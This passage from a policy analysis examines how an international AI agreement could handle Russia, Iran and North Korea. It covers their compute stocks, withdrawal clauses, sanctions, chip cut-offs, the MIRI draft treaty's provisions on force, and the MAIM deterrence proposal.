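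Recorders could reduce this problem if Russia left them running. The other side could store the hashes during the suspension and check a sample once relations improved, so the gap left by missed inspections would not have to be permanent. It would have the hashes from the start, unlike the camera recordings that Iran kept from 2021 and never handed over, and it would know at once if Russia switched the recorders off. It would still need Russia to hand over the original data to find out what the chips had been doing.

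## What an agreement could do about refusal, breach and withdrawal

Proof of a violation changes little unless the other parties respond, and how strongly they need to respond depends on what the violator could do with AI on its own. An agreement to cap large training runs could probably start without Russia, Iran or North Korea, since none of them makes advanced chips or seems to have many. A rule on nuclear command would make little sense without Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and needs very few chips to automate part of it. Incident notification would work among any governments that joined, but would be most useful between those most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

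### What the three states have

Russia is the strongest of the three in AI, but it is well behind the leaders. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes models such as GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank, as niche products for the domestic market. According to Kommersant, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, puts Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models about six months behind American ones. He blames a shortage of computing power and expects the gap to last. Gref has an interest in making the gap sound small, and Russian customers seem less impressed with Russian models than he is. Kommersant reports that clients of the main Russian cloud platforms used foreign models several times more in 2026, and that most of the demand had shifted to Chinese ones.

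The supercomputers that Yandex and Sberbank built before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine give a rough minimum for Russia's computing power. According to the companies, the four largest had about 4,500 Nvidia A100 chips in total. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so this equals roughly 1,500 H100s. Bryanski's *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* reports that Russia still trains its models on machines from before the war, and that Ukrainian drones targeted some Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026.

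Resellers added an unknown number of chips to Russia's stock after Western governments imposed sanctions. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, citing Novaya Gazeta, puts these grey-market imports at thousands of servers in 2024 but only dozens in 2026. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) also reports a sharp fall from thousands, although the two accounts may share a source. If each server held eight chips, a common number for training, a thousand servers would hold 8,000. Russia could therefore have the equivalent of tens of thousands of H100s, but this guess could be several times too high.

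Much less public information is available about Iran. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a stated speed of 0.56 × 10^15 operations a second. Supercomputers are rated using more precise arithmetic than AI training needs, so Simorgh was probably comparable to about ten H100s. Iran has had years to buy more chips since then, but it may also have lost some in two wars. Kiselev notes that Iranian technology companies boomed in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them, after which many entrepreneurs gave up.

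North Korea has not publicly shown a large AI model or data centre, and UN sanctions bar it from importing chips. But it has money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, that would pay for about 48,000 chips if North Korea could find a seller. Outsiders could not easily rule out that North Korea has a few hundred good chips, or that Iran has a few thousand.

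### The case for starting without them

All three states depend on foreign chip makers. Russia's most advanced plans for domestic chipmaking aim for 65-nanometre technology by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading edge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Sberbank would like to buy Chinese processors, probably Huawei's, but it would have to compete with much larger Chinese customers such as ByteDance, which has ordered $5.6 billion worth of one Huawei model. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best Chinese chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Even if Russian companies got more chips, they would struggle to power them, because utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres, as IntelliNews reports.

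Whether China joins therefore matters more to a compute cap than whether Russia does. If China joined and stopped exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement, Russia would lose its most realistic source of new ones. Without China, the agreement would be missing the world's second AI power, which would be a much bigger problem than Russia's absence. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, so inspectors need the cooperation of fewer governments.

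Starting without the three states would also prevent them from delaying the agreement for everyone else, as missing ratifications have delayed the CTBT's entry into force. An AI agreement could take effect once the main chip-producing countries had ratified it.

### How outsiders could still matter

Outsiders matter more when the cap is lower. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,500 H100s would need about 19 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest proposal, but more than five years to reach 10^26. Even the reduced trade in smuggled servers could supply enough chips to exceed the lower cap, since fifty servers with eight H100s each would reach it in 72 days.

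Outsiders can also use models they did not train. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took more computing to train than the 10^24 cap would allow. A state could also steal the weights of a better model, and North Korea's hackers have already broken into well-funded companies. Running a stolen model for many users takes a lot of chips, but a small team of hackers or weapons engineers would need far fewer.

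A country short of chips can also rent computers abroad. Bryanski reports that a new decree, which Putin signed after the drone attacks, lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. In Kazakhstan, where Russian firms operate freely, the financial company Freedom Holding has said it is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Nothing suggests that Russian companies will get to use them, and Freedom Holding's founder cut his business ties with Russia in 2022. But inspectors who checked only where chips were would miss a Russian customer renting them from a Kazakh owner.

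Companies can also move their computing into Russia. IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* describes Chinese companies as the biggest customers for new Siberian data centres, partly because Russian law requires them to store Russian users' data in the country. If China accepted a compute cap and Russia did not, a Chinese company might be tempted to use those data centres to train models that it could not train at home.

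Research is harder to contain than chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post on cheating, cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods with less computing power than 16 H100 chips. Many of those advances still had to be shown to work at larger scale, which chip controls would make harder. In a companion post on countries outside the agreement, the team judges that a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's computing advantage. It worries more that a few leading researchers might move to such a state, or that companies there might undercut competitors bound by the rules.

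These risks are real, but most would exist even without an agreement. They are better reasons to set the cap high enough to enforce, protect model weights and check who rents computers than to wait for North Korea to sign.

### How the MIRI draft treats countries that stay out

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give countries strong reasons to join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision. The treaty would cut non-members off from chips and the equipment to make them, and would forbid members to help them with banned research. The companion post adds two inducements, access to the coalition's computers and help with the cost of monitoring, and one penalty, bans on importing AI services from non-members.

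Article XII of the draft would also authorise force. If a member had credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

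Unauthorised AI development that broke the draft's limits would automatically count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Because the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a Russian bank that trained a chatbot on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 could give another country grounds for an attack. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate might prevent the attack, but the attacker would first decide whether its own use of force met that requirement, and the coalition's Executive Council would review the decision afterwards.

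A treaty also cannot legally impose duties on a country that has not accepted it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Members would agree not to treat a protective action as aggression, but Russia, as a non-member, could still treat it as aggression and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

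It would be hard to persuade Russia or Iran to accept the governing arrangements. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement for everyone by consensus. A short-notice inspection would also need consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory, and China could block one in Russia. Russia has wanted equal status with the United States for decades, but it would be joining an agreement that the United States and China ran.

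MIRI's researchers answer that leaders who understood the danger would accept these risks. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify global enforcement. Someone who puts the risk that high may well prefer a risk of war to a race for superintelligence, but someone who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept Article XII. The supply controls make sense under either view, and governments could adopt them without the clause on force.

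A reader of the post on cheating raised a different objection, that a Latin American drug cartel might collect surplus chips and hire researchers who had lost their jobs. A member of the team replied that there would be little surplus, because people could still use monitored chips to run existing models, and that governments would pursue chip smugglers much as they pursue smugglers of other dangerous technologies. The post's guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents might escape monitoring. Even at the low end, someone who owned all of those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, so the plan depends on keeping them scattered.

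### Leaving with notice

The four main nuclear treaties have almost the same exit clause. Like the NPT's, each lets a country leave over extraordinary events, and the country itself decides whether events qualify. The table compares these clauses with two proposals for AI agreements, one of them from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

| Agreement | Notice | Reasons required | Duties that survive exit |
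|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Extraordinary events, explained in the notice | None in the treaty; the safeguards agreement also ends |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | The same | None |
| New START | 3 months | The same | None |
| CTBT (not in force) | 6 months | The same | None |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Large groups of chips and chip-making equipment stay under outside control or disabled; the state still faces protective actions |
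| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None specified |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months Finke gives. Under general treaty law, a country that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, but this has made little practical difference in North Korea's case.

Notice clauses gave hardly any warning of the failures in the record. North Korea gave one day's notice before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia suspended New START without using the exit clause, and it concealed its INF violation. The United States, by contrast, waited the full six months before leaving the ABM and INF treaties. Notice periods bind governments that are willing to leave openly, so an AI agreement would need the same response ready for a suspension as for a withdrawal.

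The two AI proposals have different notice periods because they address different dangers. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up, in which case members would need to leave quickly to stay ahead. He proposes four months, based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, and would omit the exit clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues worry about the departing member, so they want a year to remove or disable its chips.

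A duty to surrender chips on withdrawal would address what North Korea did, which was to leave a treaty and keep what it had built. But a government that intended to race would have a strong reason not to give notice, since it could stay in and cheat, or suspend its participation and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Iran would be very unlikely to accept a switch that Washington controlled. It might accept licences more readily if they lapsed only when several governments agreed, but then a friendly government could protect a country that cheated.

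Finke describes another unusual clause, in the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, which prevents a country at war from completing its withdrawal until the war is over. A similar clause in an AI agreement would keep members legally bound when they most wanted to leave, but Russia's conduct since 2022 suggests that a country at war would stop complying anyway.

### How far AI could advance during the notice period

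Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, roughly the pace of recent estimates, its growth during a notice period is

2^(months of notice ÷ 4).

At one doubling every four months, the length of the tasks AI systems can handle would increase by a factor of about 1.7 during three months' notice and about 2.8 during six. It would double during Finke's four months and increase eightfold during the twelve months in the MIRI draft. If systems could handle eight-hour tasks when a country gave notice, they would be able to handle tasks of about 13 hours after three months, 23 hours after six and 64 hours after twelve.

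The calculation shows that the technology could change considerably while governments debated their response, so they would have to plan it in advance. How much more dangerous AI would become is a separate question. The measure usually counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time, and most of the test tasks involve software. A system that can work twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful for designing a weapon.

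It also describes the world's leading systems rather than those of the withdrawing country. Russia's progress depends on how many chips it has and whose methods it can copy. If the agreement worked, its members would also be advancing more slowly. The time a forbidden training run takes is a better guide for a country that already had the hardware. With 1,000 H100s, such a country could complete three runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another, within a three-month notice period if inspectors had already gone.

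### What past responses achieved

| Response | Example | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | North Korea from 1993 | No penalty until the first nuclear test in 2006, then increasingly heavy sanctions | Years of delay, while North Korea built its arsenal |
| Automatic sanctions | Iran, 2025 | UN sanctions returned despite Russian and Chinese opposition | Iran abandoned a new arrangement for inspections |
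| Withheld supply | Fuel oil for North Korea, 2002 | No concession | North Korea ended its plutonium freeze within weeks |
| Withheld supply | AI chips for Russia since 2022 | Russian developers fell short of computing power | Smuggling, and a search for Chinese chips |
| Reciprocal suspension | New START, 2023 | Russia lost the same data it was withholding | The United States recovered no information |
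| Force | Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Destroyed or badly damaged the three known enrichment plants | Two wars, and inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium |

The Security Council has become less useful since it imposed its heaviest sanctions on North Korea in 2017. Russia and China vetoed new sanctions in May 2022. In March 2024, while it was buying North Korean weapons, Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing sanctions. Referring a country to the Council over AI could at best work against Iran or North Korea, and only if Russia and China agreed. It could not work against Russia, China or the United States, because each can veto any penalty.

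Automatic sanctions avoid the veto, but the Security Council first has to approve the procedure, as it did for Iran in 2015. Russia would be unlikely to accept a procedure that could apply to itself. Supplier countries could achieve much the same without a Council vote by agreeing among themselves to stop chip deliveries and cloud access once an independent panel finds a serious breach. To avoid repeating the imbalance in the Iran deal, their agreement would also need to give Iran or Russia some remedy if a supplier stopped delivering without such a finding.

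Withholding supplies transfers best to AI, because chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that loses its supplier falls steadily further behind. The threat works only on a country that is receiving chips, which is its main weakness. Russia already faces an embargo and would lose little more by breaking an AI agreement. Members would have to supply something valuable, raising L in the earlier inequality, before they could threaten to take it away. North Korea responded to the complete cut-off of fuel oil in 2002 by ending its plutonium freeze, which suggests that it would be better to stop supplies in stages.

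Reciprocal suspension makes sense between countries with similar capabilities. If China stopped letting inspectors into its data centres, the United States could do the same, and both would lose something. The threat would not deter North Korea, because it would lose nothing it values if the United States stopped complying. Lifting the cap on everyone because one small country had cheated would also increase the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

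Force has a mixed record. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have ended the project, but after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for protective actions, but UN inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

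A large data centre is an easier target than an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but its owner can copy the models elsewhere and move any chips that survive. Russia has already responded to Ukrainian drone attacks by making it easier for its companies to use data centres abroad, which are harder to attack and perhaps harder for foreign inspectors to trace.

### Deterring breaches by threatening sabotage

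Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state which tried to gain control of the world through AI would threaten every rival's survival, so rivals would try to stop it. The rivals would start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and that governments should make the standoff more stable, for example by agreeing on how attacks would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

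MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state promises to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike before its rival succeeded, relying on intelligence about how close the rival was. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is much harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Russia concealed a missile programme for years, even though missiles need test flights that satellites can see. A government that misread the evidence might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

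Even successful sabotage might not delay a program for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. An AI developer can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. Repeated attacks might slow the developer for longer, but its engineers would also learn from them how to defend the next run.

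According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a government can deter a rival by convincing it either that its project will fail or that the punishment will outweigh the gain. Cutting off chips does the first without killing anyone. The threat of punishment would be most credible against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and which the United States and Israel have already bombed. It would be much less credible against Russia, the most capable of the three in AI, because an attack on a Russian data centre could start a nuclear war.
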